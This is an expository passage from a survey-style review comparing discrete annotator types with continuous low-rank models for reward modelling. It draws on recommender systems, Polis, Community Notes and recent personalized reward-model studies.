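If someone has shares of 0.6 and 0.4 in two classes that rate a film 5 and 2 on average, Hofmann's model predicts a rating of 3.8. The model draws a class afresh for each rating, so these shares describe a lasting mixture of tastes, unlike the probabilities in EM-DPO's E-step.

Matrix factorization drops the requirement that the shares be positive and add up to one. It gives user u a vector p_u and item i a vector q_i, each with d numbers, and predicts

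rating = μ + b_u + b_i + p_u·q_i

Here μ is the average of all ratings, b_u measures how generously the user rates, and b_i measures how well people like the item in general. The inner product p_u·q_i adjusts the prediction to the user's tastes. If μ + b_u + b_i is 3.5, the user's vector is (0.8, −0.5) and the film's vector is (1.0, 0.4), the adjustment is 0.8 − 0.2 = 0.6 and the prediction is 4.1.

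One common way to fit the vectors alternates between two regressions:

1. Start with small random vectors for all users and items.
2. Hold the item vectors fixed and find the vector for each user that best predicts her known ratings.
3. Hold the user vectors fixed and find each item's vector in the same way.
4. Repeat until predictions of held-out ratings stop improving.

Each regression minimizes the squared errors plus a regularization penalty, ρ times the squared length of the vector, which keeps a user with few ratings close to the average user. Suppose d = 1, every film she has rated has q = 1, and she rates each one a star higher than μ + b_u + b_i. After n ratings, the regression gives p_u = n/(n + ρ). If ρ is 5, that is 0.17 after one rating, 0.50 after five and 0.80 after twenty. A new user therefore gets nearly the same recommendations as everyone else at first, and they reflect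 her own tastes more as she rates more films. PReF can't start a new user at the average in this way, because its formula has no term like b_i.

Types are a special case of this model. If each user's vector has a 1 in the position for her type and 0 elsewhere, and each film's vector lists the types' tastes for it, the inner product gives all users of a type the same adjustment. A system with five types can therefore make only five different sets of adjustments. A system with five factors also stores five numbers per film, but it can give each user her own set of adjustments by storing one additional short vector per user.

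The approach became prominent through the Netflix Prize. In October 2006, Netflix offered a million dollars for reducing its own system's error by 10 per cent and released about 100 million ratings, which filled only 1.2 per cent of the table of 480,189 customers by 17,770 films. That December, a competitor who called himself Simon Funk published a simple way to fit the vectors using only the known ratings, and factorization became central to the leading entries. On the test data, the root mean squared error was 0.9525 stars for Netflix's system and 0.8567 for the winning entry of 2009. The winners blended many models, so the improvement doesn't measure how much factorization contributed. The contest also didn't directly compare vectors with types.

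A low-rank reward model such as LoRe or PReF uses the same inner product, with an annotator in place of the user and a response in place of the film. The user's generosity b_u cancels out because it adds equally to both responses in a comparison. The larger difference is that thousands of people rate the same film, whereas a chatbot's response may have only one reader. A reward model therefore has to compute the response's vector from its text, while a film's vector can come from its ratings alone. Sarwar and colleagues' method would fail with so few readers, because it needs people who have rated both items.

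### Placing a new user

A recommender system can't estimate a new user's preference vector from ratings until the user has given some, which is known as the cold-start problem. Discrete types help because the system has only a few possibilities to tell apart. If answers contained no noise, two well-chosen yes-or-no questions could separate four types, whereas estimating a vector of 20 numbers without regularization would take at least 20 ratings.

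Some systems cluster past users and train a decision tree to choose which items a new user should rate. *High Accuracy and Low Regret for User-Cold-Start Using Latent Bandits* (2023) replaces the tree with the probability that the new user belongs to each group, which it updates after every rating. It then asks about the items that will identify the new user's group fastest, and reports higher accuracy than earlier methods. Models with discrete types can therefore choose informative questions, as continuous models like PReF do, and EM-DPO could add such a step.

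A bandit is a problem in which a system repeatedly chooses one of several actions, such as which film to recommend, and learns the reward only of the action it chose. Regret is the total reward it loses compared with always choosing the best action. In a latent bandit, which Odalric-Ambrym Maillard and Shie Mannor introduced in 2014, the rewards depend on the user's hidden type, or cluster. Pal, Suggala and colleagues (2023) write in *Optimal Algorithms for Latent Bandits with Cluster Structure* that Maillard and Mannor's guarantees covered special cases, such as when the system already knows every cluster's rewards or every user's cluster.

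Hong, Kveton and colleagues (2020), in *Latent Bandits Revisited*, assume that a company has learned the types from past users and only needs to find the newcomer's. One of their algorithms keeps a list of types that are still consistent with her responses. It picks the type and action that promise the highest reward, and drops a type from the list once the rewards fall too far short of that type's predictions. With K types, n rounds and noise of size σ, they prove that

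regret ≤ 3K + 2σ√(6Kn log n)

The regret bound for a bandit algorithm that knows the types depends on the number of types, not the number of actions. Without that knowledge, worst-case regret is at least of the order of √(Mn), where M is the number of actions and n is the number of rounds. With 1,000 films and five types, knowing the types reduces regret by a factor of about 14, ignoring constants and logarithms.

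The advantage depends on how well the types fit. If the predicted rewards can be wrong by up to ε, the bound grows by 2εn, which increases in proportion to the number of rounds. More data on past users can make ε very small if the types are real. But for someone between two types, even perfectly estimated types give wrong predictions. Suppose that the films chosen for her nearest type give her 0.1 less reward each time than her own favourites would, and that learning her individual tastes from scratch costs a total of 3√n. The losses are then as follows:

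| Recommendations so far | Total loss with the nearest type | Total loss while learning her own tastes |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 10 | 30 |
| 900 | 90 | 90 |
| 10,000 | 1,000 | 300 |

The type is the better choice for the first 900 recommendations and an increasingly bad one afterwards.

### Starting from a type and moving away

A recommender system can use both discrete types and a continuous space by first estimating a user's preferences from her type, then adjusting the estimate as she rates items. Hong and colleagues tested this on MovieLens, using 1,353 people who had each rated at least 200 films. They factorized half of the ratings into vectors of 20 numbers and grouped the users' vectors into five clusters. In each round, the simulation offered a user 20 films and computed the reward from a separate factorization of the other half of the ratings.

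The simpler algorithms assume that every user has exactly the tastes of her cluster's centre. A more flexible algorithm represents each cluster as a normal distribution around its centre. In each round, it draws a cluster and then a taste vector from that cluster, with probabilities based partly on the user's earlier rewards, and recommends the film that best suits that vector. Economists fit the same kind of model, a mixture of normals, to consumer choices. The algorithm applies it to one new user at a time.

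The simpler algorithms adapted to users faster than standard bandits that had the film vectors but no information about past users. The flexible algorithm ended with the highest average reward, and its lead over the equivalent simple one was especially large among the worst-served tenth of users, whom a cluster's centre is likely to describe poorly.

The experiment supports starting with types, but it doesn't show that types are necessary for a good start. The standard bandits had to learn each user's vector without knowing how tastes vary in the population. Hong and colleagues did not include the natural continuous alternative, an algorithm that starts from a single normal distribution fitted to all past users. The simulation also generated rewards from the inner product of two vectors, so it assumed that a factorization describes people correctly.

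Types are harder to use when they have not been learned in advance. In *Latent Contextual Bandits and their Application to Personalized Recommendations for New Users*, Zhou and Brunskill (2016) learn the type structure from earlier users while the system is running, and report lower regret than standard methods. But Pal and colleagues note that in some cases this algorithm's regret bound grows in proportion to the number of rounds.

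Their own algorithm, LATTICE, learns the clusters and their favourite items together. With N users, M items and T recommendations in total, learning about each user separately gives regret of the order of √(MNT). If the number of clusters is small and fixed, LATTICE reduces this to √((M + N)T), ignoring logarithmic factors. For 1,000 users and 1,000 items, the regret is about 22 times smaller. LATTICE finds the clusters by using a low-rank method to fill in the table of rewards, so it derives the discrete types from a continuous technique.

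Pal and colleagues also allow people in the same cluster to differ by at most ν in their reward for any item. But people in different clusters must then differ by more than 20ν on at least one of their favourite items. Pal and colleagues say any constant above 1 could replace 20, but even this weaker condition rules out a continuum, because a continuum has no such gaps.

Kausik, Tan and Tewari (2024), in *Leveraging Offline Data in Linear Latent Bandits*, extend the idea to continuous tastes. They assume that users' preference vectors have D coordinates but lie in an unknown subspace with only d dimensions, as in a low-rank reward model. Their method learns the subspace from short records of past users and then searches within it for the new user's position. With N past records and T rounds, and leaving out logarithms, regret is at most of the order of

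the smaller of D√T and d√T × (1 + √(DT/(dN)))

If D = 100, d = 5 and T = 100, the bound without past records is 100√T. It falls to 10√T with 2,000 records and to 5.5√T with 200,000. A system can therefore use past users' records to learn about a new user quickly without assuming that anyone belongs to a type.

Overall, the evidence from recommender systems favours continuous vectors for people who have given many ratings and offers some support for types when people have given very few. Many annotators never give more than a few, as in the LM Arena data. But even with two known votes, classes came first in only one of Breese and colleagues' four tests, and their lead over the Bayesian network in that test was not statistically significant. EM-DPO also lacks the second stage that worked best for Hong and colleagues, in which a user's estimated preferences move away from those of her type.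 A developer who wanted both stages could fit a low-rank reward model, describe the annotators' weights with a few normal distributions, and use those distributions as the starting point for each new annotator.

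## Are types easier to interpret than a continuous space?

A developer can assign new annotators to types without knowing what the types mean. Chidambaram and colleagues make the stronger claim that types are interpretable, which four checks would test. A person who reads a type's outputs should be able to describe its preferences in words. The type should reappear in new data, or when the algorithm starts from a different point. It should match something known about its members, such as their politics. And someone should be able to base a decision on it. The same checks apply to an axis or a position in a continuous space.

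### Axes without a fixed meaning

In a low-rank model such as PReF, an annotator's reward for a response is e·Vw. Here e is the list of numbers that represents the response, the columns of the matrix V are the shared reward functions, and w lists the annotator's weights on them. For any invertible matrix R,

(VR)(R⁻¹w) = Vw

so replacing V by VR and every w by R⁻¹w leaves all predictions unchanged. Suppose the shared functions score brevity and caution, and an annotator has weights (1.2, 0.8). The functions "brevity plus caution" and "brevity minus caution" with weights (1.0, 0.2) give her exactly the same rewards. Her second weight is 0.8 in one description and 0.2 in the other, and no amount of data could favour either.

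Researchers often name an axis by measuring its cosine similarity to a direction that stands for a concept, such as helpfulness. *Reward Basis Decomposition for Interpreting Preference Heterogeneity* (Eldagla, Rane and colleagues, 2026) points out that a suitable R can give a column of V any cosine similarity to that direction. R can't change each annotator's complete reward function Vw, the differences between annotators' reward functions, or the set of reward functions the model can represent (the column space of V). It therefore makes sense to ask how an annotator would rank ten responses, but not what her third weight means.

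Several remedies give the axes more meaning. LoRe allows only weighted averages of the shared functions, which rules out most choices of R, though not all. For example, if types A and B again have β = (2, 0) and (0, 2), and every annotator's weight on A is between 0.25 and 0.75, then a basis of (1.5, 0.5) and (0.5, 1.5) describes the annotators as well as A and B do. A wider basis, such as (3, −1) and (−1, 3), also fits equally well, even if some annotators are exactly at A and others exactly at B. Choosing between these bases requires another rule, such as preferring the narrowest one that fits.

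Eldagla and colleagues drop LoRe's constraint and split each person's weights into a shared part and an individual deviation, w = w̄ + δ. They interpret the population direction Vw̄ and each person's direction V(w̄ + δ), neither of which depends on R. Penalties on the two parts determine the split. With the penalties they chose, the population direction is almost exactly the average of the individual directions.

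If a researcher still wants separate axes, Eldagla and colleagues suggest applying singular value decomposition to the deviations, then a varimax rotation, which turns the axes so that each has a few large loadings and many small ones. This makes the axes reproducible, but the rule for choosing them is a convention. Eldagla and colleagues leave sparsity to future work. It would encourage each shared function to depend on only a few features, which might make the function easier to name.

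Another test used Community Alignment, a dataset of preferences collected in five countries, to check whether the population direction reappears when the model is refitted. Ten fits from different random starts gave almost identical directions, with an average cosine similarity of 0.9999. Fits to two separate halves of 941 annotators gave directions with a similarity of only 0.37, but their scores for new pairs of responses had a correlation of 0.92. Directions with quite different coordinates can therefore score responses similarly, so a researcher should compare two models' predictions before concluding that the models differ.

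Naming the direction was harder. To find a direction for a concept, the researchers had a language model write pairs of responses that differed in that concept, then averaged the differences between their embeddings. For repetition, two language models given the same prompts produced directions with a similarity of −0.25, so whether a direction counted as repetitive could depend on which model wrote the examples. The average similarity between the two models' directions across six concepts was 0.67. The population direction had a similarity of at most 0.08 to any of eleven concept directions, although seven of these similarities were larger than chance would explain.

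An axis can also reflect an accident in the data. Eldagla and colleagues found that LoRe's released code formatted preferred responses as plain text and rejected ones as lists with brackets and quotation marks. Every shared reward function converged on the direction that separated the two formats.

### Naming a type

Types have an advantage for interpretation. Replacing two types' reward functions with mixtures of the two would change the model's predictions, because each annotator has exactly one type. If the data are enough to determine the types, only their numbering is arbitrary. Four types can be numbered in 24 ways, and type 2 in one run may be type 4 in the next, so researchers have to match types by their preferences before comparing runs.

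Chidambaram and colleagues' discussion of fairness shows how easily people can attach names to types. Their table of regrets for the opinion data only numbers EM-DPO's four types, but in the text they attribute the third type's regret to Mexico and the zero regrets to Britain, Indonesia and Pakistan. These names follow the order in which the paper lists the countries. EM-DPO is not given country labels, however, so its third type need not correspond to Mexico.

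Matching can't help when the types change. Suppose annotators' preferences are spread evenly along a line. Two types divide them in the middle and three types divide them into thirds, so the new middle type takes half its members from each of the old types. A developer who had named the original two would have to name the types again. Fitting the model from different starting points can also produce different types. A developer could test for this by fitting the model twice and counting how many pairs of annotators share a type both times.

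Naming a type also hides how much its members differ. "The cautious type" suggests a group with a boundary, but it might cover everyone from mildly to extremely cautious. A developer can get a short, readable list without implying that such boundaries exist by fitting a continuous model, choosing a few annotators whose positions are close to most of the others, and reading responses adapted to each of them.

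### Polis and Collective Constitutional AI

Polis is an open-source web application in which people write short statements about an issue and vote on each other's. Taiwan used it to deliberate on how to regulate Uber. Small, Bjorkegren and colleagues (2021), in *Polis*, describe how it forms groups:

1. It records agreement as 1, disagreement as −1 and a pass as 0. It fills in missing votes with the average vote on each statement and drops anyone with fewer than seven votes.
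2. Principal component analysis reduces each person's votes to two coordinates. A correction moves people with few votes away from the centre of the map, where the filled-in averages would otherwise place them.
3. K-means divides the map into between two and five groups. Polis chooses the number with the best silhouette coefficient, which measures how much closer people are to their own group than to the nearest other group.
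4. For each group, Polis finds the statements on which its members' votes differ most from everyone else's.

The axes of this map are no easier to name than those of a low-rank model. *The Polis visualisation*, from the University of Melbourne, states that the axes "do not represent any particular comment or variable". Instead, Polis explains the groups through statements. Participants can click on a group to read what distinguishes its members, so the groups pass the check that types can be described in words. But Polis always divides participants into at least two groups. People spread evenly along a line form no distinct groups, yet dividing them in the middle would give a silhouette coefficient of about 0.63, where 1 means perfectly separated groups.

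Polis also uses the groups to find common ground. For each statement, it multiplies the probabilities that a member of each group agrees. A statement with 95 per cent agreement in one group and 40 per cent in the other scores 0.38, while one with 75 per cent in both scores 0.56. Small and colleagues call this group-aware consensus and intend it to protect minorities.

Huang, Liao and colleagues (2024), in *Collective Constitutional AI*, used this score to choose principles for a version of Constitutional AI, a method that trains a language model to prefer responses that fit a written list of principles. A sample of 1,002 American adults contributed 1,127 statements, and the researchers kept 275 after removing duplicates and unusable ones. Polis sorted the participants into two groups. The researchers then took the statements with the highest group-aware consensus until they had 95 distinct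 ideas, the number in the constitution that Anthropic was already using. This put the cut-off at 0.723. Since neither group's probability can exceed 1, every chosen statement needed at least 72 per cent agreement in both groups.

The groups affected only the choice of principles. Unlike EM-DPO, the method trained one model for everyone. The groups didn't need descriptive names, and Huang and colleagues call them A and B. They chose not to break down the votes by demographic characteristics, to protect privacy and avoid seeming to speak for particular groups. Their analysis therefore doesn't show whether A and B differ by age, gender, income or region.

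The boundary between groups can still affect which principles are chosen. Suppose 40 people are on the left of a map, 20 in the middle and 40 on the right. Everyone on the left and in the middle agrees with a statement, as do half of those on the right. If k-means groups the middle with the left, the statement scores 0.50. If it groups the middle with the right, the same votes give a score of 0.67.

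*Alignment as Jurisprudence* (2026) praises written principles as easier for the public to understand and debate than the choices of paid annotators, but criticizes the collective process as a kind of majority rule. Requiring agreement in both groups partly answers this criticism, because the larger group can't outvote the smaller one, but it doesn't protect minorities too small to form a group. The figure for group B shows 386 members, so 50 members rejecting a principle would lower the group's agreement by only 13 percentage points.

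### Community Notes

Community Notes lets users of X add short notes to misleading posts and rate each other's notes. Wojcik, Hilgard and colleagues (2022), in *Birdwatch*, designed the original system, whose name was Birdwatch. They contrast it with Polis because it looks for agreement in a continuous space, without dividing people into groups. It predicts the rating that user u gives note n by matrix factorization, as recommender systems do:

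rating = μ + i_u + i_n + f_u f_n

Here μ is the general level of ratings, i_u is the rater's leniency, and i_n is the note's helpfulness to people of any viewpoint. The positions of the rater and the note, f_u and f_n, are single numbers instead of vectors. According to *Algorithmic Intervention Decreases Polarization in Content Moderation* (2026), a note is labeled helpful if i_n is at least 0.40 and unhelpful if i_n is −0.08 or less.

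The penalties used in fitting the model favor notes that are rated highly across viewpoints. The penalty on i_n is 0.15 times its square, while the penalty on f_n is only 0.03 times its square. Suppose that every rater of a note is at f_u = 1 and gives it a rating 0.6 higher than μ and the rater's leniency predict. The smallest penalty that accounts for the extra 0.6 comes from i_n = 0.1 and f_n = 0.5, so the note falls well short of the threshold. If half the raters are at 1 and half at −1 and all give it the same high rating, no value of f_n can account for the extra 0.6, so nearly all of it goes into i_n and the note qualifies.

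Wojcik and colleagues checked the result against a known characteristic, political party. In a survey of Twitter users who were not Birdwatch contributors, nearly 80 per cent of Democrats and close to half of Republicans found the selected notes helpful. Perceived helpfulness exceeded that of notes chosen by simpler methods by about 3 percentage points among Democrats and 10 points among Republicans. *Two Fault Lines* (Andreou and Sirivianos, 2026) also cites a comparison across 13 countries, in which the platform's axis aligned with independent measures of left and right. A continuous position can thus match a known characteristic as well as a type can.

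Using one axis also avoids the rotation problem, because once the penalties fix the axis's scale, only its sign is arbitrary. Wojcik and colleagues tried a second axis, but found that additional axes explained little more and "reduced interpretability and replicability". *Consensus Stability of Community Notes on X* (2026) uses 200 axes, but only to measure how similar raters are. Rotating all the axes together leaves these similarities unchanged, so nobody needs to interpret the individual axes.

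A single axis is simple but leaves out some of the disagreement. Andreou and Sirivianos refitted the model to 212.9 million ratings and found that disagreement has at least two dimensions. On a smaller, more recent set of ratings, the error in predicting held-out ratings was 0.377 with no axis, 0.309 with one, 0.290 with two and 0.289 with three. They used singular value decomposition to fix the rotation of the axes. They interpret the first axis as left versus right, and the second as trust in institutions, because notes about COVID and Ukraine were the most extreme on it.

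When the researchers learned raters' positions without any notes on COVID or Ukraine, the second dimension still helped to predict ratings of those notes, so people's other ratings contain a second lasting viewpoint. But the second axis of this fit correlated equally weakly with the first and second axes of the full fit (0.26 in absolute value), so that viewpoint may or may not be trust in institutions.

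The first axis comes closest to dividing raters into types. Andreou and Sirivianos use a coefficient that equals about 0.33 for a normal distribution, 0.56 for an even spread and 1 for two equal groups with no variation inside them. On the first axis it was 0.38 across all raters and 0.60 among those with at least 50 ratings. The penalties pull people with few ratings towards the centre, which hides the two camps. Even 0.60 is much closer to the value for an even spread than to the value for two separate types. The second axis showed no sign of camps at any level of activity.

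With a one-axis model, outsiders can't see that a note divides people along the second axis. Among notes that had at least 100 ratings and barely divided left from right, X published 71.5 per cent of those nearest the centre of the second axis and 11.7 per cent of those furthest from it. Under the current rule, X wouldn't have published the furthest notes with a two-axis model either, because their helpfulness scores are low in both models, but there would have been a record of which raters supported them.

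### What an outsider can see and contest

| | Polis in Collective Constitutional AI | Community Notes |
|---|---|---|
| How people differ | Membership of one of two groups | Position on one axis |
| What counts as agreement | High agreement in both groups | High helpfulness after allowing for positions |
| What outsiders can obtain | Anonymized votes, the analysis and the final principles | Recent ratings and the scoring code, but not X's positions for notes |
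| Choices they might dispute | Moderation, the number of groups, the cut-off, the rewording of statements | The number of axes, the penalties, the thresholds, which raters count |

Groups are easier to discuss than positions in a continuous space, because someone who objects to a principle can look up how group B voted on it without knowing any linear algebra. When notes are scored in a continuous space, a person whose note remains hidden can't name a group that blocked it. The aggregation still determines which information users see, as *Auditing the Auditors* (2026) points out.

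Outsiders' ability to check a decision depends more on whether the data and code are released than on whether the method uses groups. Andreou and Sirivianos fitted their main model in about three hours on one graphics processor. In an earlier check, their estimates of helpfulness almost perfectly separated the notes that X had published from those it had rated unhelpful. But X keeps only the latest version of the data online, so the file behind their main results is no longer available. Huang and colleagues released their votes and analysis, so others can investigate oddities in the results. For example, the published group sizes add up to 1,094, although the study had 1,002 participants. Outsiders can also compare the principles with the original statements, but the researchers had no direct measure of whether the trained model follows the principles.

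### Fairness rules with and without types

Some fairness rules require annotators to be divided into groups. Chidambaram and colleagues' min–max rule limits the regret of the worst-off type, and group-aware consensus requires a probability of agreement for each group. If groups such as countries or age bands are already known, a developer can apply these rules without learning types from annotators' choices.

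When preferences are continuous, a developer can minimize the average regret of the worst-off tenth of annotators. A continuous population has no worst-off type to protect, and protecting the single worst-off person isn't practical. If preference weights follow a normal distribution, someone with stronger preferences can always lose more, so the largest regret has no limit.

The two rules can disagree. Suppose half of all annotators belong to type A and the others have no regret under either of two policies. Under the first policy, everyone in type A has a regret of 1. Under the second, half of type A has no regret and the other half has 1.8, so the type's average is 0.9. The second policy is better by the min–max rule, but it raises the regret of the worst-off tenth from 1 to 1.8. Minimizing the regret of the worst-off tenth accounts for differences within a type, but it requires an estimate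 for each person. When people have given only a few answers, some will appear to be worst off only because the model's estimates of their positions are wrong. Averaging over a type reduces this noise.

Group-aware consensus also has a continuous counterpart:

exp(average of log P(agree | position) over the population)

If everyone has a 90 per cent chance of agreeing, the continuous score is 0.90. Group-aware consensus is 0.81 with two groups and 0.59 with five, so it falls as Polis divides the same people into more groups. But it gives a small group as much influence as a large one. Suppose 5 per cent of people have a 10 per cent chance of agreeing, and everyone else has a 90 per cent chance. The continuous score is 0.81, while group-aware consensus is 0.09 if the minority forms its own group. Types can therefore protect a small minority more strongly, provided that the clustering algorithm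 identifies it.

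## Which description predicts real preference data better?

Neither discrete types nor continuous positions have shown a clear advantage in predicting real judgements of language-model outputs. Most studies compare continuous models with a single shared reward, and the gains from modelling individuals are usually small and sometimes absent. Whether annotators form types matters for prediction only if a model can detect lasting differences between them.

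### Do individual weights improve predictions?

Eldagla and colleagues designed Reward Basis Decomposition (RBD) partly to answer this question. RBD splits each annotator's weights into a shared part w̄ and a deviation δ. Setting every δ to zero after fitting leaves one reward for the whole population, and the change in accuracy measures how much the individual weights contribute.

The researchers applied RBD to two datasets, PRISM and Community Alignment. In PRISM, about 1,500 people from 75 countries scored chatbots' answers, many of them to questions about values. The researchers used data from 1,029 of these people and tested on 15,754 comparisons, with a median of 15 per person. From Community Alignment, they used data from 200 people who had each made at least 50 comparisons in English, with a median of 225. An existing reward model with eight billion parameters, which they did not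 retrain, turned each response into 4,096 numbers.

On Community Alignment, the existing reward model predicted 64.0 per cent of held-out choices and RBD predicted 67.0 per cent. The whole improvement came from the shared reward, as removing the individual deviations changed accuracy by 0.07 percentage points, with a standard deviation of 0.19. Dropping the penalty on δ gave a similar result, and the individual deviations didn't improve accuracy for the 37 people with at least 250 comparisons either. On both datasets, a person's own reward predicted their held-out choices about as well as the reward of another randomly chosen person.

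Individual weights didn't help with new annotators either. The researchers fitted RBD to 140 people from Community Alignment, kept the shared part fixed, and estimated only δ for the other 60. The table gives accuracy in per cent, averaged over three runs.

| Comparisons from each new annotator | Existing reward model | Shared reward | Shared reward with individual weights |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 63.8 | 66.6 | 65.4 |
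| 10 | 63.8 | 66.6 | 65.5 |
| 25 | 63.8 | 66.6 | 66.3 |
| 50 | 63.8 | 66.6 | 66.1 |

This second test isn't fully independent of the first. RBD can represent differences between new annotators only along the reward functions it learned from the original 140 people. If those functions missed the ways in which people differ, collecting more answers from a new annotator wouldn't reveal those differences.

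Moderate differences in taste may also have little effect on accuracy. Suppose that a reward difference consists of a part shared by all annotators and a part specific to each one. Suppose also that both parts and the noise in choices are normally distributed, and that the shared part alone predicts 67 per cent of choices. Knowing the individual part perfectly would then raise accuracy to only 69.3 per cent if its variance is a quarter of the shared part's, and to 75.6 per cent if the variances are equal. An estimate based on limited data would achieve only some of this gain. The results are therefore evidence against large differences of the kind that RBD can represent, but are compatible with modest ones.

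### How strong a difference can the method detect?

A finding of no benefit could also mean that the method can't detect individual tastes. Eldagla and colleagues checked this by creating 60 personas, each liking some of ten concepts and disliking others. All the personas judged the same pool of 1,200 responses, and they disagreed on 37 per cent of the pairs. Averaged over four runs, a persona's own reward predicted its held-out choices about 40 percentage points better than another persona's reward did. In one run, a single shared reward was 52 per cent accurate, compared with 91 per cent for the personas' own rewards.

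These personas are closer to two types than their design suggests. With only one shared reward function, RBD learns one ranking of the responses, and a persona's weight can only strengthen, weaken or reverse it. The model can therefore make only two sets of predictions about which response wins. It was still 89 per cent accurate, so two types with opposite tastes could have done equally well. On Community Alignment, the same one-function model reversed the ranking for only 13 of 1,000 fitted annotators (200 people in each of five runs).

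The second check used real responses from PRISM with an artificial preference added. The researchers divided annotators into two groups and picked a direction in the 4,096-dimensional space. In every comparison, they replaced the existing difference between the two responses along that direction with an artificial one, which pointed one way for the first group and the opposite way for the second. Accuracy was 54 per cent without the artificial difference and 83 per cent when it was half as long as the median difference between two responses. Fifteen comparisons per person were enough to reach 83 per cent.

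The added preference was very strong. If differences between responses pointed in random directions, their typical size along any one direction would be 1/64 of their length, and the added difference was about 32 times that. This is only a rough guide, because real differences are not spread so evenly. The only other strength in the published results is eight times larger still. Testing a series of weaker preferences would show how small a difference the method can detect.

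Eldagla and colleagues accept that their checks don't rule out "weaker or differently encoded individual preferences". The existing reward model learned to score responses for people in general, so its 4,096 numbers may leave out some of what people disagree about. Tastes may also depend on the subject. Someone might want short answers about cooking and long ones about medicine, and fixed weights on general features would miss that difference.

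The shared reward varies between datasets. The one learned from PRISM predicted 59.8 per cent of choices on Community Alignment, compared with 63.6 per cent for the existing reward model and 70.5 per cent for the reward learned from Community Alignment. The datasets differ in their participants, prompts and chatbots, and any of these could explain the gap. If a type model were fitted to both datasets together, its types might therefore reflect the datasets rather than kinds of people.

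### The correction to LoRe's accuracies

Bose and colleagues had reported much better results for individual weights with LoRe, the low-rank model. When Eldagla and colleagues ran LoRe's released code, they found the formatting fault described in the previous section, which made every preferred response recognizable from its punctuation. After they formatted both responses the same way, LoRe's held-out accuracy fell from about 98 per cent to about 59 per cent, no better than the existing reward model's. They also found that the code took its reference reward from an internal layer of the existing model instead of the layer that produces the score.

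According to Eldagla and colleagues, private correspondence with LoRe's authors indicates that the formatting fault affected the published accuracies, but they do not cite a public correction. The fault probably didn't affect the earlier comparison on Reddit summaries, where all the methods were between 60 and 67 per cent accurate. They should have scored far higher if punctuation had revealed the answers.

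Other researchers have since found smaller gains from LoRe on the same kinds of data. *Uncertainty-Aware Variational Reward Factorization via Probabilistic Preference Bases for LLM Personalization* (Lee, Kweon and colleagues, 2026) tested LoRe with a different base model. The table gives accuracy in per cent for annotators not in the training data.

| Data | Single reward, Bose and colleagues | LoRe, Bose and colleagues | Single reward, Lee and colleagues | LoRe, Lee and colleagues |
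|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reddit summaries, 100 comparisons per training annotator | 60.0 | 66.2 | 59.0 | 61.0 |
| Reddit summaries, 150 comparisons per training annotator | 64.3 | 66.7 | 60.4 | 61.0 |
| Simulated users close to ten types | 86.4 | 93.3 | 90.5 | 88.6 |

LoRe kept a small lead on the human judgements but lost it on the simulated ones. One possible reason is that Lee and colleagues retrained the whole base model, which may have improved the single reward more than it improved LoRe.

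On Community Alignment, the corrected LoRe was 3.2 points less accurate than the existing reward model. It predicted 99.5 per cent of the choices it was trained on but only about 61 per cent of new ones, so it had mostly memorized its training data. RBD predicted 72.5 per cent of its training choices and 67 per cent of new ones. Eldagla and colleagues attribute the gap to RBD's penalties on large weights, so the gap is not evidence about how annotators differ.

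### Results that favour personalization

*SynthesizeMe! Inducing Persona-Guided Prompts for Personalized Reward Models in LLMs* (Ryan, Shaikh and colleagues, 2025) presents a method that describes each user in words. A language model generates explanations for the user's past choices, and the method keeps those that lead to correct predictions and uses them to write a short persona. It then adds the persona and some past choices to the prompt of a language model judge, which predicts the user's next choice.

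The test data came from 131 users of Chatbot Arena (now LM Arena) and 723 PRISM participants, each with at least five comparisons. The researchers kept only questions that GPT-4o-mini rated as suitable for personalization and pairs on which five language-model judges disagreed. They set aside half the users for testing. The table shows percentage accuracy with Llama 3.1 8B.

| Method | Chatbot Arena | PRISM |
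|---|---|---|
| Judge without information about the user | 53.7 | 52.8 |
| Judge with persona and past choices | 61.6 | 55.2 |
| VPL | 54.9 | 58.2 |
| PAL | 56.7 | 54.2 |
| Single reward model | 68.3 | 64.3 |
| Reward model with persona and past choices | 69.7 | 62.7 |

The 95 per cent confidence intervals are ±4 to 6 points on Chatbot Arena and ±1.2 to 1.8 points on PRISM. Information about the user clearly helped the judge, which had no training on these datasets. With the larger Llama 3.3 70B, accuracy on Chatbot Arena rose by about 0.8 points for each additional past choice in the prompt.

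Some of this improvement may have nothing to do with the individual, because past choices also show a judge what the dataset's users tend to like. Another person's choices might have helped almost as much. Ryan and colleagues made a similar comparison for the personas, using GPT-4o-mini to judge whether each one matched what PRISM participants had said they wanted from a language model. With the 70B model, 56 per cent of personas matched their own user's wishes, while 46 to 47 per cent matched those of a random user. The personas therefore contain some information about individuals, but also much that would fit anyone.

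The single reward model was 6 to 13 points more accurate than VPL and PAL, but the comparison favoured it because it had more training data. The researchers trained it on the full datasets apart from the test choices, because it doesn't need several answers from each user. The filtered training set for the personalized models had only 23 Chatbot Arena users and 280 PRISM users. The comparison between the last two rows is fairer because both models used the full data. Across three model sizes and both datasets, adding personas and past choices never changed the reward model's accuracy by more than the margin of error.

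Lee and colleagues propose a low-rank method, variational reward factorization (VRF), which does better than a single reward on the same training data. They retrained all of Qwen3 0.6B, a much smaller language model, and averaged five runs. The table gives accuracy in per cent, averaged over training annotators and new ones.

| Method | PRISM | Reddit summaries, 150 comparisons each |
|---|---|---|
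| Single reward | 60.1 | 60.9 |
| VPL | 59.2 | 57.7 |
| LoRe | 60.0 | 61.7 |
| PAL | 60.8 | 61.2 |
| VRF | 61.8 | 62.9 |

VRF beats a single reward by 1.7 points on PRISM and 2.0 on the Reddit summaries, compared with 4.9 on the simulated users who resemble ten types. Simulated users differ much more clearly than the people in these datasets, or at least in ways that are easier to learn. EM-DPO's results on invented personalities may be a poor guide to real annotators for the same reason.

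It isn't clear how much of VRF's gain comes from modelling individuals. Lee and colleagues don't report results with the same weights for every annotator, as RBD's test does, or with weights swapped between annotators. For new PRISM annotators, VRF's lead over PAL, the next-best method, was largest (1.9 points) when the methods had only one comparison from each person. The researchers attribute this to better use of patterns that annotators share. That is plausible, because one comparison reveals very little about an individual, but it means the lead is not mainly evidence of lasting individual tastes.

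The gain also depends on training details. VRF makes less confident predictions when the reward functions weighted most heavily for an annotator disagree about a pair. Removing this feature lowered PRISM accuracy to 58.2 per cent, below that of a single reward, as did removing a penalty that keeps the shared functions distinct. With both in place, VRF's predicted probabilities on PRISM typically differed from the actual frequencies of choices by 2.7 percentage points, compared with 8.4 for the single reward.

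The three studies differ in several ways that could explain their results:

| | Eldagla and colleagues | Ryan and colleagues | Lee and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|
| Base model | Reward model with 8B parameters, not retrained | Llama with 3B to 70B parameters | Qwen3 with 0.6B parameters, fully retrained |
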